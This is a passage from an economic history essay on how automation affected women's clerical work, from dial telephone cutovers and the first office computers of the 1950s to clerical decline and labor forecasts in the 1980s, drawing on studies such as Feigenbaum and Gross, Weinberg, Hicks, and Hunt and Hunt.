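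The productivity effect, in which a cheaper product leads to more hiring, probably did not create the jobs either, because dial service did not usually make calls cheaper. Newspapers reported that rates typically rose at the cutover, because telephone companies cited the cost of the new equipment when they asked regulators for an increase.

Calls did connect a little faster. AT&T's tests in 1923 found an average saving of 2.4 seconds per call. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that a business telephone carried about 2,150 calls a year, so the saving comes to

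2,150 calls × 2.4 seconds ÷ 3,600 = about 1.4 hours a year.

If every Bell business telephone in the country had been on dial in 1922, the total would have been about 8 million hours, or the working time of some 4,000 people. But those hours were spread over almost six million telephones, a few seconds at a time, so few businesses would have hired a typist because of them.

The new jobs do not appear to have come from another technology that happened to reach these cities at about the same time as the dial. Electricity and motor vehicles were the most likely candidates in the 1920s and 1930s. If either had spread unusually fast in cities with cutovers, the number of electricians, car mechanics or truck drivers per head should have risen there. Feigenbaum and Gross found no such rise, nor any among machinists or delivery men.

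This makes a general local boom less likely, but other changes could still have created work for waitresses and typists without affecting mechanics. Drugstores, for example, were hiring more and more food service workers in these years. If lunch counters opened first in the kind of town that got dial service, counts of truck drivers would not show it.

### New uses for typists

Feigenbaum and Gross favor the explanation that employers found new work for the women whom telephone companies no longer hired. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this reinstatement. When automation makes a kind of worker easier to find, firms have more reason to create tasks for those workers.

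Typing and waitressing were not new in the 1920s, so the new uses would have been new settings for existing skills. For example, a doctor who had always written his own notes might hire a stenographer to take them down. Stenography and note-taking were both old, but "medical stenographer" was a new job title that appeared in this period. Secretarial work was also spreading to more kinds of business. The five industries with the most secretaries, typists and stenographers employed 63% of them in 1910, while the top five in 1940 employed 46%.

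Feigenbaum and Gross tested whether cutovers contributed to this by dividing each city's industries into those that had employed someone in a given occupation in an earlier census, going back to 1900, and those that had not. Young women's typing and secretarial work grew significantly only in industries that had not previously employed anyone in that work in the same city. These industries account for most of the growth in typing shown in the table above.

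Help-wanted advertisements offer separate evidence that employers were looking for more workers. Feigenbaum and Gross searched digitized newspapers from 1,056 cities, 119 of which had cutovers, and counted the issues with a page containing both "help wanted" and a job title. After a cutover, the count rose by roughly 20% for typists and for waitresses but did not change for stenographers or secretaries. The method is crude, because a page can contain both phrases without advertising the job. The lack of an increase for stenographers is also odd, because their work overlapped so much with typists'. Still, if the only change had been an increase in applicants, employers would have had less need to advertise.

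These findings fit the idea of new uses for labor, but restaurant work grew more than typing did and shows no comparable move into new industries. Feigenbaum and Gross think their categories may be too coarse to detect such a move, since restaurants and hotels employed over 90% of food service workers in every decade, or that existing restaurants may simply have wanted more staff. The evidence for new uses therefore covers at most the 0.52-point growth in typing, which equals about a third of the jobs lost at switchboards.

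Even for typing, an industry could start hiring without a new idea. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some lawyers and doctors may have wanted a stenographer all along but could not compete with the telephone company for suitable young women. In that case, their demand for stenographers had not changed, and they hired one because more women were available, perhaps at slightly lower pay. This is the ordinary supply explanation. Distinguishing it from the new-idea explanation would require knowing whether wages fell by a few percent, and the wage data are too imprecise for that.

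City growth may also be part of the explanation. Many of these places were small, and in a town where only the bank and the courthouse had ever employed a typist, almost any later typist would count as working in a new industry. Offices across the country were hiring typists, for the reasons given in the section on typewriters. The comparison with other cities removes this national trend, but not any faster growth in the cities that switched to dial. There is a hint that secretarial work was already growing before cutovers, which makes faster local growth a real possibility.

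In *Automation and the Future of Young Workers*, an earlier version of the study, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) wrote that the effects of the dial might have been worse if demand for such workers had been flat or falling, or if the next generation had not stayed in school longer. They added that automation may itself have been one of the reasons demand was growing, and that they could not fully separate the two explanations. The later versions add evidence for new uses of labor but do not settle the question.

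*New Frontiers* (2023), by Autor, Chin and colleagues, traced new kinds of work over eight decades using the internal manuals that US Census Bureau staff consulted to classify people's descriptions of their jobs. A new title in a manual was a sign that a new specialty had emerged, often a specialized version of an older job, such as medical stenographer. Feigenbaum and Gross could not do the same with the original census answers, since most secretaries just told the census taker "secretary", so they had to use the industry a woman worked in as a stand-in for what she did there.

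*New Frontiers* also proposes that new specialties emerge when demand for an occupation's output rises, for example because of trade or a growing population, since a bigger market makes it worthwhile to specialize. A growing city with more patients and lawsuits would then acquire medical and legal stenographers whether or not its telephone exchange had switched to dial, so the dial may not explain why such jobs appeared. The project starts in 1940, just as the dial study ends, so it cannot show which process was at work in these cities. But it makes it plausible that clerical jobs could keep taking on new tasks for decades. Feigenbaum and Gross cite an earlier version as showing that clerical occupations grew quickly between 1940 and 1980 while their tasks changed.

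Advance notice may have helped too. Because companies planned cutovers years ahead, a fourteen-year-old could learn from the newspaper that the exchange would not be hiring when she left school. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some girls changed their studies or career plans as a result. School attendance did not rise after cutovers, but girls who would have been in school anyway could have taken typing instead of another subject. No one has tested this explanation, and it would account better for the young women who became typists than for those who became waitresses.

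### Where absorption was weaker

The average effect was almost zero, but the effect differed greatly between cities. Feigenbaum and Gross divided the cities into quarters in several ways and estimated the effect of a cutover on young women's employment in each quarter. The effect differed between quarters when cities were divided by the severity of the local Depression, measured by the fall in retail sales per person between 1929 and 1933, and when they were divided by manufacturing's share of the city's employment in 1910. The table gives the estimated change in the share of young women working, in percentage points.

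| Quarter of cities | By severity of the Depression | By share of manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Second | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Third | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Highest | −2.0 | −0.6 |

The results worsen with each step up in the severity of the Depression. The difference between the mildest and worst quarters is 3.6 points, with a standard error of 1.2, so it is unlikely to be chance. Finding other work depends on other employers wanting to hire, and a lawyer with no clients has no need for a stenographer.

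The sizes of these effects are harder to believe than their direction. Across all the cities, the cutover eliminated operators' jobs for 0.66% of young women. A fall of 2.0 points in employment is three times as large, so the lost operators' jobs cannot account for most of it, even if nothing replaced them. In the mildest quarter, employment rose by more than twice the number of jobs lost, and it is not obvious how dial telephones could cause that. Cities with cutovers probably differed from their neighbors in other ways that affected how they fared in the 1930s. For example, a city growing fast enough to need dial service may have had more to lose when its trade collapsed.

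It is also unclear whether the timing of a cutover mattered. Feigenbaum wrote in the Broadstreet post that young women in cities automated during the Depression fared "a lot worse" than those in cities automated before or after it. But in the study published in 2024, Feigenbaum and Gross report that their main results do not depend on the decade of the cutover. That is surprising, because the number of young, white, American-born women with jobs grew by 27% in the 1920s and by less than 2% in the 1930s. They prefer to compare places instead of periods because larger cities switched earlier, few cities switched between 1929 and 1933, and the 1930 census came when the Depression had begun but was far from its worst. The published evidence therefore shows that young women had more trouble finding other work where the slump was deeper, but it does not show whether the same was true of women whose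 exchange closed during the slump.

Morin found a similar pattern among concrete makers during the Depression in *The Labor Market Consequences of Technology Adoption*. Concrete is a useful case because producers sell it locally, so conditions can differ from county to county. Morin used the share of power generated from coal as an instrument for cheaper electricity. Where electricity became cheaper, concrete makers used more electrical equipment and needed fewer workers, but they did not produce more. The effects were stronger in counties where the Depression was worse.

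Morin's result matters here because the productivity effect depends on firms producing more, and concrete makers did not. The result supports the view that slumps make automation more harmful. But the study measures what concrete makers did, not whether the workers they no longer needed found jobs elsewhere in the county, so it is not a second test of absorption.

Feigenbaum and Gross explain the manufacturing result by pointing out that factories mostly employed men, and that a city dominated by factories had fewer of the offices, shops and restaurants that might have hired young women. This is reasonable, although factories had offices too, as Ohio's tire plants show. But in the table, the least industrial quarter of cities did unusually well, while the other three quarters had nearly the same results, all somewhat below zero. Having little manufacturing seems to have helped young women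 find other work, but among the more industrial cities the amount of manufacturing made hardly any difference.

The effects were about the same in cities with diverse industries as in specialized ones, although Feigenbaum and Gross had expected that a variety of employers would make the lost jobs easier to replace. The number of electricians or car mechanics in a city, which they used as a sign of how quickly it took up new technology, did not matter either. They divided the cities in five such ways and made three comparisons in each, so one or two differences could appear by chance. The result for the Depression is the more trustworthy of the two because it is larger and follows a consistent order.

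## How offices adjusted to their first computers

American businesses began installing computers in 1954, when offices were growing and experienced typists were hard to find. By 1958 about one American worker in seven was a clerk, up from one in twenty in 1910, as Paschell and Willis (1958) report in *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Officeworkers*, a career guide from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Clerks who lost their tasks to a computer therefore had a much better chance of finding other work than operators whose exchanges switched to dial during the Depression.

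The most detailed evidence of what happened to these workers comes from *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation* (Weinberg, 1960), a Bureau of Labor Statistics study of 20 large private offices that installed computers between 1954 and 1956. Almost nobody in these offices was laid off in the first year, but hardly any of the clerks whose work the computer took over got one of the new computer jobs. Nearly nine in ten of those jobs went to men.

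### Preparing a payroll by computer

All but one of the 20 offices already did this work largely with punched cards, so the computer replaced older machines as well as work by hand. In a typical punched-card payroll, clerks checked the time sheets and a card-punch operator keyed each employee's hours onto a card. A second operator often keyed the hours again to catch mistakes. Other workers sorted the cards, combined them with cards that held each person's rate of pay, and carried the stack from machine to machine to work out the pay and print the checks. Clerks then entered the new totals in each employee's record, checked that the figures agreed, and filed everything.

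After an office installed a computer, clerks still checked the time sheets and operators still punched the hours onto cards, which a machine copied onto magnetic tape. For each employee, the computer read the hours and the pay record, calculated the pay and deductions, and wrote an updated record onto a new tape. A printer then produced the checks from that tape. The computer eliminated most of the machine work between punching and printing, all of the posting, and much of the checking and filing. Clerks still handled unusual cases, such as a missing time sheet.

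One manufacturer had needed five days to prepare a payroll for 2,000 employees, but with a computer it needed only two days for 4,000. An insurance company that had taken four days to process 141,000 premium bills could now process 200,000 in two. Weinberg points out that such savings look impressive because each covers one narrow operation. None of the companies could measure how much more productive the office as a whole had become.

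The computer also created new kinds of work. A systems analyst studied how the office did a job and planned how a computer could do it. A programmer turned the plan into hundreds or thousands of instructions and tested them, which could take from a few months to more than a year. Operators ran the computer from its control desk, or console, and looked after the tape machines and printers.

Card punching grew too, because these computers could not read handwriting and companies had to transfer their old paper records to cards. At most computer installations, card punchers outnumbered the rest of the computer staff. But one insurance company in the study used 2.5 million fewer cards a month once it had a computer.

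### What happened to 2,800 clerks

Weinberg and his colleagues followed everyone in the office units whose work moved to the computer, from six months before the installation until a year after it. The table shows where 2,808 employees of 18 offices were at the end of that period, as percentages of each age group.

| One year after installation | All | Under 45 | 45 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same position | 53.3 | 48.9 | 68.2 |
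| In a new position in the same unit | 19.7 | 21.3 | 14.3 |
| In another unit | 9.9 | 10.1 | 9.5 |
| In the computer unit | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Had quit | 11.7 | 14.9 | 0.9 |
| Had retired or died | 1.5 | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| On leave of absence | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Discharged or laid off | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The units now employed about 25% fewer people, though only nine had been laid off and another 13 discharged. Altogether, 427 employees had left and 331 had moved to other units, or 27% of the original group, so the companies had replaced very few of them.

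Tabulating machine work shrank more than most. The share of the group doing it fell from 22% before the computer to 15% a year later. Most of the operators who changed to a different kind of work went back to jobs without machines, such as calculating figures and keeping records. Posting, checking and record-keeping fell much less, from 26% of the group to 22%. Departures alone would explain most of that drop, since 15% of the whole group had left.

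After the 18 months, 31% of the employees who stayed with their companies were in a higher grade and 1.4% were in a lower one. Weinberg notes that some of these promotions would have happened anyway. He had no comparison group of offices without computers, so the study cannot show whether the clerks did better or worse than usual.

Most companies did not cut the pay of employees they moved to lower-grade jobs. One insurance company moved a tabulating machine operator with 23 years' service to a routine clerical job several grades lower but kept the salary the same. About 5% of supervisors ended up in fairly routine clerical or machine work and probably lost some prestige.

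### How the companies avoided layoffs

Offices moved their work to computers gradually, unlike telephone exchanges, which usually switched to dial overnight. An official at one of the companies that Weinberg studied said that the change to a computer "never occurs between Friday evening and Monday morning". Companies took almost three years, on average, to go from first investigating computers to normal operation. They spent about 16 months deciding whether to buy one and another 15 months waiting for delivery. They then moved work to the computer one job at a time, and some ran the old and new methods side by side for months.

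Most of the companies promised that nobody would lose a job or pay because of the computer. They kept this promise mainly through attrition, as telephone companies had also done. Some cut hiring throughout the office so that clerks from the affected units could fill vacancies elsewhere. Others relied on overtime or hired temporary workers, particularly married women, whose jobs they could later give to permanent staff.

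One insurance company planned its attrition even more deliberately. It moved women, and men likely to be called up for military service, into units it expected to automate later, because it thought they were less likely to stay.

Paschell and Willis describe clerical turnover as exceptionally high because so many young women left to marry or care for children. Some employers gave turnover as a reason for buying a computer. But the departures in Weinberg's table amount to only about 10% a year, far below the 40% that AT&T sometimes recorded among operators. The true rate was probably higher, since the table leaves out anyone hired after the study began. At 10% a year, resignations and retirements could not shrink a unit by a quarter within 18 months, so the companies also had to find other positions for people.

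Finding other jobs for employees was sometimes difficult. Some departments at one company accepted clerks they did not particularly need because the president had promised no layoffs. Another company offered about 30 employees jobs in a different city. Only about a quarter accepted, and the company later found places for the rest.

The new computer units may have opened jobs for workers from affected units by taking people from elsewhere in the office. Of the 915 people they employed in the 20 offices, about 690 came from office units that the computer had not directly affected. If an accountant became a programmer, a clerk could move up into the accountant's job and leave a place for someone from the payroll unit. Weinberg did not trace such chains of moves, so it is unclear how often they happened.

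Employees in seven of the offices had unions, whose contracts usually gave some preference to people with longer service. A railroad's agreement gave the strongest protection. For up to five years, depending on length of service, it protected displaced employees from pay cuts and paid their moving costs if they had to relocate. Anyone laid off would receive benefits for six months to five years, or a lump sum. Few telephone operators had similar protection when their exchanges automated.

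### What the layoff count leaves out

The companies made these adjustments when unemployment among clerical workers was low, between 2.4% and 2.8% from 1955 to 1957. Weinberg says it is not known whether enough people would have quit during a recession to make layoffs unnecessary. At the end of 1958, after Weinberg's count had ended, one company whose business had shrunk dismissed some clerks whose work had gone to the computer. This is only one case, but it suggests that no-layoff policies depended partly on growth.

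The count may also miss job losses outside its 18 months. The companies had been planning for much longer than the six months before installation, and any vacancies they left unfilled before those six months are not counted. Some officials told Weinberg that many adjustments came more than a year after installation. He also did not survey the employees. He mentions that a few people quit because they disliked their new positions, but he does not say how many, so some of the departures were less voluntary than they look.

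The affected units were also a small part of each office, about 5% of its employees on average. To see whether computers had a wider effect, Weinberg looked at total employment in 17 of the offices between December 1953 and December 1957. It grew by 7%, while the number of clerical workers nationwide grew by about 15%. Employment rose by at least 15% in six offices, rose by less in seven, and fell in four.

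The affected units were too small to explain this difference. An average office had about 4,000 employees, of whom about 200 worked in the affected units. A 25% cut in those units would remove 50 jobs, but the office would have needed 320 more employees to match the national growth rate. Several companies said they had cut back on hiring, overtime and part-time work after installing a computer, so computers may have slowed growth in other units too. But large, established offices may have been growing more slowly than others anyway, and the four years include the time before the computers arrived. So the comparison is weak evidence that computers slowed the growth of office work.

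It is also hard to say how many people the companies would have hired without a computer. The affected units lost about 700 jobs. The companies laid off only nine people, so most of that loss was in jobs that no longer opened up for newcomers. But the offices had 915 people in computer jobs when Weinberg studied them, so they had probably added at least as many jobs as they had cut. The new jobs did little for young women looking for their first office job, though. Weinberg reports the age and sex of 173 outsiders whom the companies hired for computer work, and 17 of them were women.

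After studying offices around San Francisco, the sociologist Ida Hoos estimated in *When the Computer Takes Over the Office* (1960) that automation eliminated five office jobs for each one it created. Weinberg's figures don't come close to that ratio, but timing could explain much of the difference. A company had to hire and train programmers before it could automate most of its work, so a count made soon after installation would include much of the new computer staff but only some of the eventual job losses. Hoos's ratio may therefore be a better guide to the long-term effect on office jobs, although it came from a single region.

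The government's own forecast fell between the two. In 1958, Paschell and Willis predicted that computers would slow the growth of clerical employment but have no large effect for several years. They expected plenty of openings into the early 1960s even for file clerks and billing-machine operators, mostly because so many people left these jobs. Secretaries, receptionists and stenographers seemed safest because their work required judgment or contact with people, or had kept growing despite dictating machines.

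The first part of the forecast was correct at least until 1960. The country then had 9.6 million clerical workers, and their number was still growing faster than the labor force, though more slowly than before. Computers cannot have caused all of this slowdown, because clerical growth had already slowed after 1950 and the country had only about a thousand medium and large computer systems by early 1958.

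### Who got the computer jobs

Only 52 of the 915 people in computer jobs, about 6%, came from the units whose work the computer had taken over. The table compares everyone in those units with everyone in computer jobs, and with the outsiders hired for computer work. All figures are percentages.

| | Affected units | Computer jobs | Outsiders hired for computer jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 53.3 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
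| Under 25 | 27.9 | 19.4 | 42.8 |
| 25 to 34 | 30.5 | 45.0 | 54.9 |
| 35 to 44 | 18.7 | 25.9 | 2.3 |
| 45 and over | 22.9 | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| College graduates | 6.9 | 42.3 | 77.5 |

About 70% of the computer staff worked in planning and programming. For this work, offices typically chose men aged 25 to 34 with some college education who had worked in accounting or in analyzing office procedures. Tabulating machine operators and card punchers had a better chance of getting jobs operating the computer equipment. They made up half of the people who ran the printers and other auxiliary machines, and almost a third of the console operators.

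The difference in education may partly explain why so few clerks became programmers, but the work rarely required a degree. Most of the offices that described their requirements to Weinberg thought knowledge of accounting was enough, and very few considered advanced mathematics essential. Programmers usually took a course of four or five weeks, then practiced on the job for months.

Accounting was a harder requirement for women to meet because, as Strom found, men had largely kept them out of the profession. About 44% of the planning and programming staff came from accounting and other professional work, so companies were often choosing from a mostly male group. But this cannot fully explain the result, since the companies also hired about nine times as many men as women from outside.

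Some employers openly preferred men. Paschell and Willis report that many employers recognized that women could program but were reluctant to pay for their training, because so many women left when they married or had children. Companies also told Weinberg that the late shifts computer operators had to work were another obstacle to employing women.

Companies depended on young women's resignations to avoid layoffs, but also used those resignations as a reason not to train women for the new jobs. Rotella's argument about typists helps explain this, because typists had usually paid for their own training, while companies paid to train programmers. But trained men could leave too, and other companies were eager to hire programmers. Women's higher average turnover might have justified some caution, but it didn't justify treating a woman who planned to stay as if she were about to leave.

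Career guides gave women a more cheerful picture. The University of Minnesota's *Training and Job Opportunities*, part of an exhibit on the history of computing, quotes David Cox's 1965 assurance that women would find few barriers in programming. In another guide two years later, I. J. Seligsohn estimated that men usually outnumbered women by between seven and ten to one. Seligsohn presented this as an attraction, since a "girl programmer" would meet so many bright young men. Men had outnumbered women by about eight to one across all the computer jobs in Weinberg's offices, so if Seligsohn's rough estimate was right, women's position had changed little in a decade.

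### Card punching

Women were much more likely to find computer-related work as card punchers. Weinberg did not include card punchers among the 915 computer staff, so his figures understate how many women worked with computers. The omission also reflects how differently companies treated card punching and the jobs he counted. Card punchers were easy to replace because they needed little training. One company gave 18 routine clerks a week's training for the job, and Paschell and Willis thought typists could learn it easily.

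Hoos described card punching as monotonous work with little chance of promotion. Card punchers used the keyboard skills that had brought women into offices, but they spent the day copying figures and could learn little about how the computer processed them. The job gave women work in computerized offices but did not lead to programming.

Women still had trouble advancing through office technology in the 1980s. A 1985 Women's Bureau report, quoted by the University of Minnesota, described women clerks who had learned word processing in the hope of moving into better computer jobs or management. Preliminary research suggested that they were increasingly frustrated by the lack of opportunities.

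### Older clerks

Older clerks mostly kept their jobs but seldom got the new computer jobs. None of the 644 employees aged 45 and over was laid off, and more than two-thirds were still in the same position a year after the computer arrived. Seniority rules protected some of them, and many companies made a special effort not to disturb people with long service, but only six of the 644 moved to a computer unit.

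The clerks appear to have fared better than older telephone operators, but Weinberg followed the clerks for only one year after installation, when the companies' promises were still recent. Feigenbaum and Gross measured operators' losses up to ten years after a cutover.

Many personnel officials believed that older employees were less adaptable and slower to learn. Some also thought older employees were more responsible and careful, but most officials preferred people between 25 and 45 for computer work. Some older employees were reluctant to apply. Fourteen of the offices used aptitude tests to choose programmers, and people who had been out of school for decades worried about doing badly. One company had to promise employees that it would not show the results to their supervisors.

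Weinberg argues that age was a poor guide to who could learn the work. In the research he reviewed, older people scored somewhat lower on tests on average, but scores varied widely within every age group, and some older people did better than younger ones. Tests that rewarded speed and recent schooling also put older people at a disadvantage. When the psychologist W. A. Owens retested the same people after about 30 years, their scores had risen.

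Some of the offices had trained older employees successfully. One insurance company promoted a 46-year-old woman with 30 years' service from procedure analyst to senior programmer, raising her pay from $128 to $180 a week. Such cases show that a fixed age limit would have excluded some capable people. Weinberg chose the cases to illustrate what was possible, so they can't be used to estimate how many older trainees failed.

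### Women computer workers in the British civil service

After the Second World War, the women who ran the British civil service's office machines also operated and programmed many of its early computers. Officials regarded this as routine machine work and placed most of the women in low-paid grades with few prospects. *Programmed Inequality* (2017), by the historian Mar Hicks, describes how officials later came to see computer work as a good career for men.

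The civil service introduced equal pay in stages between 1955 and 1961, but this did little for women in the machine grades. So few men worked in them that officials said there was no male wage for the women's pay to match. During the 1960s, as the government came to see computers as tools for managing the state, it created better-paid computer posts and sought young men with management potential to fill them. Many of these men knew little about computers. Hicks describes a woman programmer who spent 1959 training two new recruits while doing her usual work, then became their assistant when they were made managers.

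The British case makes it harder to attribute women's exclusion to a lack of skill or experience, because these women already knew the work. In Weinberg's offices, by contrast, men filled most of the computer jobs from the start. But both employers preferred men once they saw computing as a path to higher positions.

Hicks also argues that pushing women out left the government short of skilled computer staff and contributed to the decline of Britain's computer industry. The evidence for this wider effect is weaker than the evidence for discrimination, because British manufacturers also had to compete with IBM, which had far more money and a much larger home market.

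## How operator, typist and secretary jobs declined in later decades

By 1980, American businesses had been using computers for a quarter century, and they employed more clerks than ever. Clerical work's share of all jobs then began a long decline, although a few clerical occupations had started to shrink earlier. The table gives census counts from *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986), which adjusted them for changes in how the census classified jobs.

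| | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | 363,000 | 374,000 | 434,000 | 315,000 |
| Secretaries | 1,006,000 | 1,539,000 | 2,876,000 | 4,058,000 |
| Typists | 61,000 | 548,000 | 1,042,000 | 800,000 |
| Stenographers | 429,000 | 283,000 | 136,000 | 92,000 |
| All clerical workers | 6,876,000 | 9,575,000 | 13,856,000 | 19,119,000 |
| Clerical share of all workers | 12.0% | 14.8% | 18.1% | 19.6% |

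The 1950 figure for typists is almost certainly too low, since their number is unlikely to have risen ninefold in ten years. Hunt and Hunt had to convert the 1950 counts twice to match later categories, and many typists were probably counted under other headings. Adding typists, stenographers and secretaries together avoids most of this problem. Their combined number rose from 1.5 million in 1950 to 4.1 million in 1970 and 4.9 million in 1980, but their share of all workers fell slightly from 5.3% in 1970 to 5.1% in 1980.

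### Operators after the war

The number of operators peaked long after dial telephones became common. There were about 197,000 women operators in 1940 and 363,000 operators of both sexes in 1950. The war had slowed the conversion to dial, and people were probably making many more long-distance calls that still needed an operator.

AT&T employed more than 350,000 operators at its peak in the late 1940s, 98% of them women, according to ETHW. This figure is hard to reconcile with the 1950 census count, which would leave only about 13,000 operators for all other telephone companies and private switchboards. In 1940, 41,000 operators had worked at private switchboards and for other employers outside the telephone industry. AT&T may have cut jobs before the 1950 census or counted its operators differently. But the large fall in the occupation as a whole came after 1970.

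The number of operators dropped by 27% during the 1970s. Hunt and Hunt attribute the losses to computers that took over information services and to better switching equipment at businesses that used telephones. Dial service had eliminated most local switching work decades earlier, so these machines reduced the work that remained.

Unions accused AT&T of deliberately creating "technological unemployment" on a mass scale. The company replied that most of the jobs were lost as people retired or left as usual. The census figures make this plausible for the 1970s, since a fall of 27% in ten years is only about 3% a year, and AT&T had once recorded turnover of up to 40%. But the reply did not fully answer the unions' complaint, because layoffs in particular towns may not show up in a national total, and attrition still left fewer openings for newcomers.

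Black women were especially exposed to this decline. AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940. By 1980, according to Hunt and Hunt, Black women were about 14% of female communications equipment operators, nearly all of whom were telephone operators. That was roughly 40,000 Black women, almost four times as many as had worked in all clerical jobs in 1930. Of Hunt and Hunt's categories of clerical work, only communications equipment operators lost jobs during the 1970s.

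Black women had therefore established themselves in the occupation shortly before it began to close to newcomers. Cutting jobs through attrition protects people who already have them, and most operators were white in the 1940s, when their number was growing fastest. A Black woman looking for her first job in 1980 no longer faced AT&T's ban, but the company needed far fewer beginners. The census counts can't show how many Black operators lost their jobs, or whether they found better or worse work afterwards.

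### Why clerical work kept growing

Some office jobs disappeared quickly. The number of tabulating machine operators nearly tripled during the 1950s, to 27,000, then fell by almost 90% by 1980 as computers replaced their machines. Stenographers lost work to dictating equipment and to managers' changing habits. There were 2.3 secretaries for every stenographer in 1950 and 44 in 1980. The number of typists was falling by the 1970s, although some of the apparent loss may reflect new job titles, since a typist who also kept her manager's diary could equally be called a secretary.

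Other jobs grew by much more. Card punching, the main work women found around the early computers, employed 75,000 people in 1950 and 382,000 in 1980. Over the same period, the number of bookkeepers rose from 744,000 to 1.8 million, and the number of bank tellers from 67,000 to 476,000.

Osterman (1986), in *The Impact of Computers on the Employment of Clerks and Managers*, used a national survey of computer installations by industry and found that, despite this growth, computers substantially reduced the employment of both groups between 1972 and 1978. Employment partly recovered after the first few years, but the net effect over the period was still negative. Osterman attributes the recovery to firms reorganizing in response to computers, which created new work for the people who gathered and used information.

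The number of clerical workers nevertheless grew by 38% in the 1970s, compared with 28% for all workers. This growth is compatible with Osterman's result, because he estimated how many clerks industries employed relative to how many they would have employed without computers. Hunt and Hunt found a similar pattern in finance and insurance, the industry that used clerks most heavily. Clerks' share of finance jobs fell slightly between 1972 and 1982, but growth in the industry and the economy added more than six times as many clerical jobs as that decline removed.

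Office and administrative support jobs rose from less than 12% of American employment in 1950 to about 17% in 1980, then fell back to their 1950s share by 2019, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022). Hunt and Hunt report higher shares, probably because they also count cashiers as clerical workers. The Upjohn Institute, an employment research organization, put the recent share at about 13%, which is still more than manufacturing's.

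The number of office workers can hold steady even as their share of employment falls. A drop in share from 17% to 12% leaves the number unchanged if total employment grows by 42%. American employment grew by more than that between 1980 and 2019, so there were probably at least as many office workers in 2019 as in 1980. Office work as a whole did not collapse, but it stopped being a growing source of jobs for women.

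The averages don't show how differently typists and secretaries fared. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) compares US employment in 1984 and 2016 by matching occupations in two editions of the government's career handbook. The number of typists and telephone operators fell sharply, while the number of secretaries grew. Machines that sped up typing threatened people who did little else, but they took over only part of a secretary's job.

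### What forecasters expected in the 1980s

Clerical employment fell in 1982 for the first time in about 25 years. The country was in a deep recession and offices were buying word processors, so nobody could be sure which had caused the drop. Several forecasters tried to estimate how many clerks offices would need by the 1990s.

The economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin were among the most pessimistic forecasters. *The future impact of automation on workers* (Leontief and Duchin, 1986) traced how computers in one industry would affect the labor and equipment that other industries needed. Hunt and Hunt analyzed its projections for 1982 to 1995, in which total employment would grow by 34% while clerical employment would fall by 1.4%. There would be 7% fewer secretaries, 18% fewer bank tellers and 72% fewer office machine operators.

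These results depended heavily on assumptions about word processors. Leontief and Duchin assumed that a word processor would save 80% of the time spent typing and that 70% of typists and secretaries would have one by 1990. They also assumed that 24% of secretaries typed full time and that the rest spent a fifth of their time typing. Typing therefore took up

0.24 + (0.76 × 0.20) = 39%

of all secretaries' time, and word processors would save

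0.39 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 22%

of it. For typists, who typed all day, the saving would be 56%.

Hunt and Hunt objected that the 80% figure apparently came from a trade magazine, while the other studies that Leontief and Duchin cited found savings of 20% to 50%. They also rejected the assumption that word processors would create no lasting extra work. When a letter is easy to change, a manager may ask for three drafts instead of one. A secretary who worked alone in a small office would also keep her job however much time she saved, because her employer still needed someone to answer the telephone.

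The model was also a poor guide to how clerks would fare compared with other workers. It assumed that only computers would raise productivity, so it exaggerated the growth of jobs that computers did not affect. For example, it projected that the number of farmers would grow by 46%.

Hunt and Hunt expected clerical jobs to grow at an average or slightly below-average rate. They thought the number of secretaries would "definitely increase", while routine back-office jobs would grow much more slowly than others. They were skeptical of David Roessner's forecast that breakthroughs in voice input and artificial intelligence would sharply reduce clerical employment in banking and insurance during the 1990s. They argued that policymakers should not rely on predictions about a technology that had been in research laboratories since the 1950s.

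The National Research Council reached a similar view in the first volume of *Computer Chips and Paper Clips* (1986). Its panel expected clerical growth to keep slowing and workers to keep shifting between clerical jobs for ten years, without requiring a fundamental change in employment policy for women. It warned that minority women, older women and those with little education might find it especially hard to change jobs, and that newcomers might struggle to find entry-level work. The panel admitted to a "large degree of uncertainty" and proposed stronger policies in case the changes were more severe than it expected. The panel had asked Hunt and Hunt to review the forecasts, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation.

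Leontief and Duchin were close to right about how far office work's share of employment would fall, but not about when. They projected that clerical workers would fall from 16.8% of all workers in 1982 to 12.4% in 1995. The NBER figures show a similar drop, from 17% to roughly 12%, but between 1980 and 2019. They do not give the share for 1995. If the share fell steadily, it would have been about 15% that year, and since total employment had grown by about a quarter, there would have been roughly a tenth more office workers than in 1980.

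On that estimate, clerical employment kept growing into the 1990s, as Hunt and Hunt predicted, but it didn't nearly keep pace with other jobs, as they had also expected. They correctly predicted that the number of secretaries would rise. Leontief and Duchin expected the number of telephone operators to stay almost exactly the same, but it fell sharply.

Forecasters who expected rapid losses overestimated how quickly offices would change, while the optimists paid too little attention to what would happen after ten years. Hunt and Hunt reasonably limited themselves to a decade because they thought longer forecasts were hardly possible. But a woman who became a typist at 20 in 1985 would reach retirement age around 2030, so a ten-year forecast covered less than a quarter of her working life.

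### How a shrinking occupation ages

An occupation can shrink for decades with few layoffs if young people stop entering it. Suppose a typing pool has five women, aged 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, with an average age of 40. Ten years later, the oldest has retired and the firm has hired nobody. The pool has lost a fifth of its jobs, and the average age of the remaining four is 45. If the firm had hired a 20-year-old, the average would still be 40.

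Older workers also have more to lose by changing occupation, so they are more likely to stay. Autor and Dorn (2009), in *This Job is “Getting Old”*, tested this idea with 330 occupations that covered all American employment between 1980 and 2005. The average worker became 3.3 years older over this period because the baby boomers were aging. For each percentage point of total employment that an occupation lost, its workers aged by a further 0.78 years. (A whole percentage point is a very large loss for one occupation, since secretaries, the largest clerical group, made up only about 4% of all workers in 1980.)

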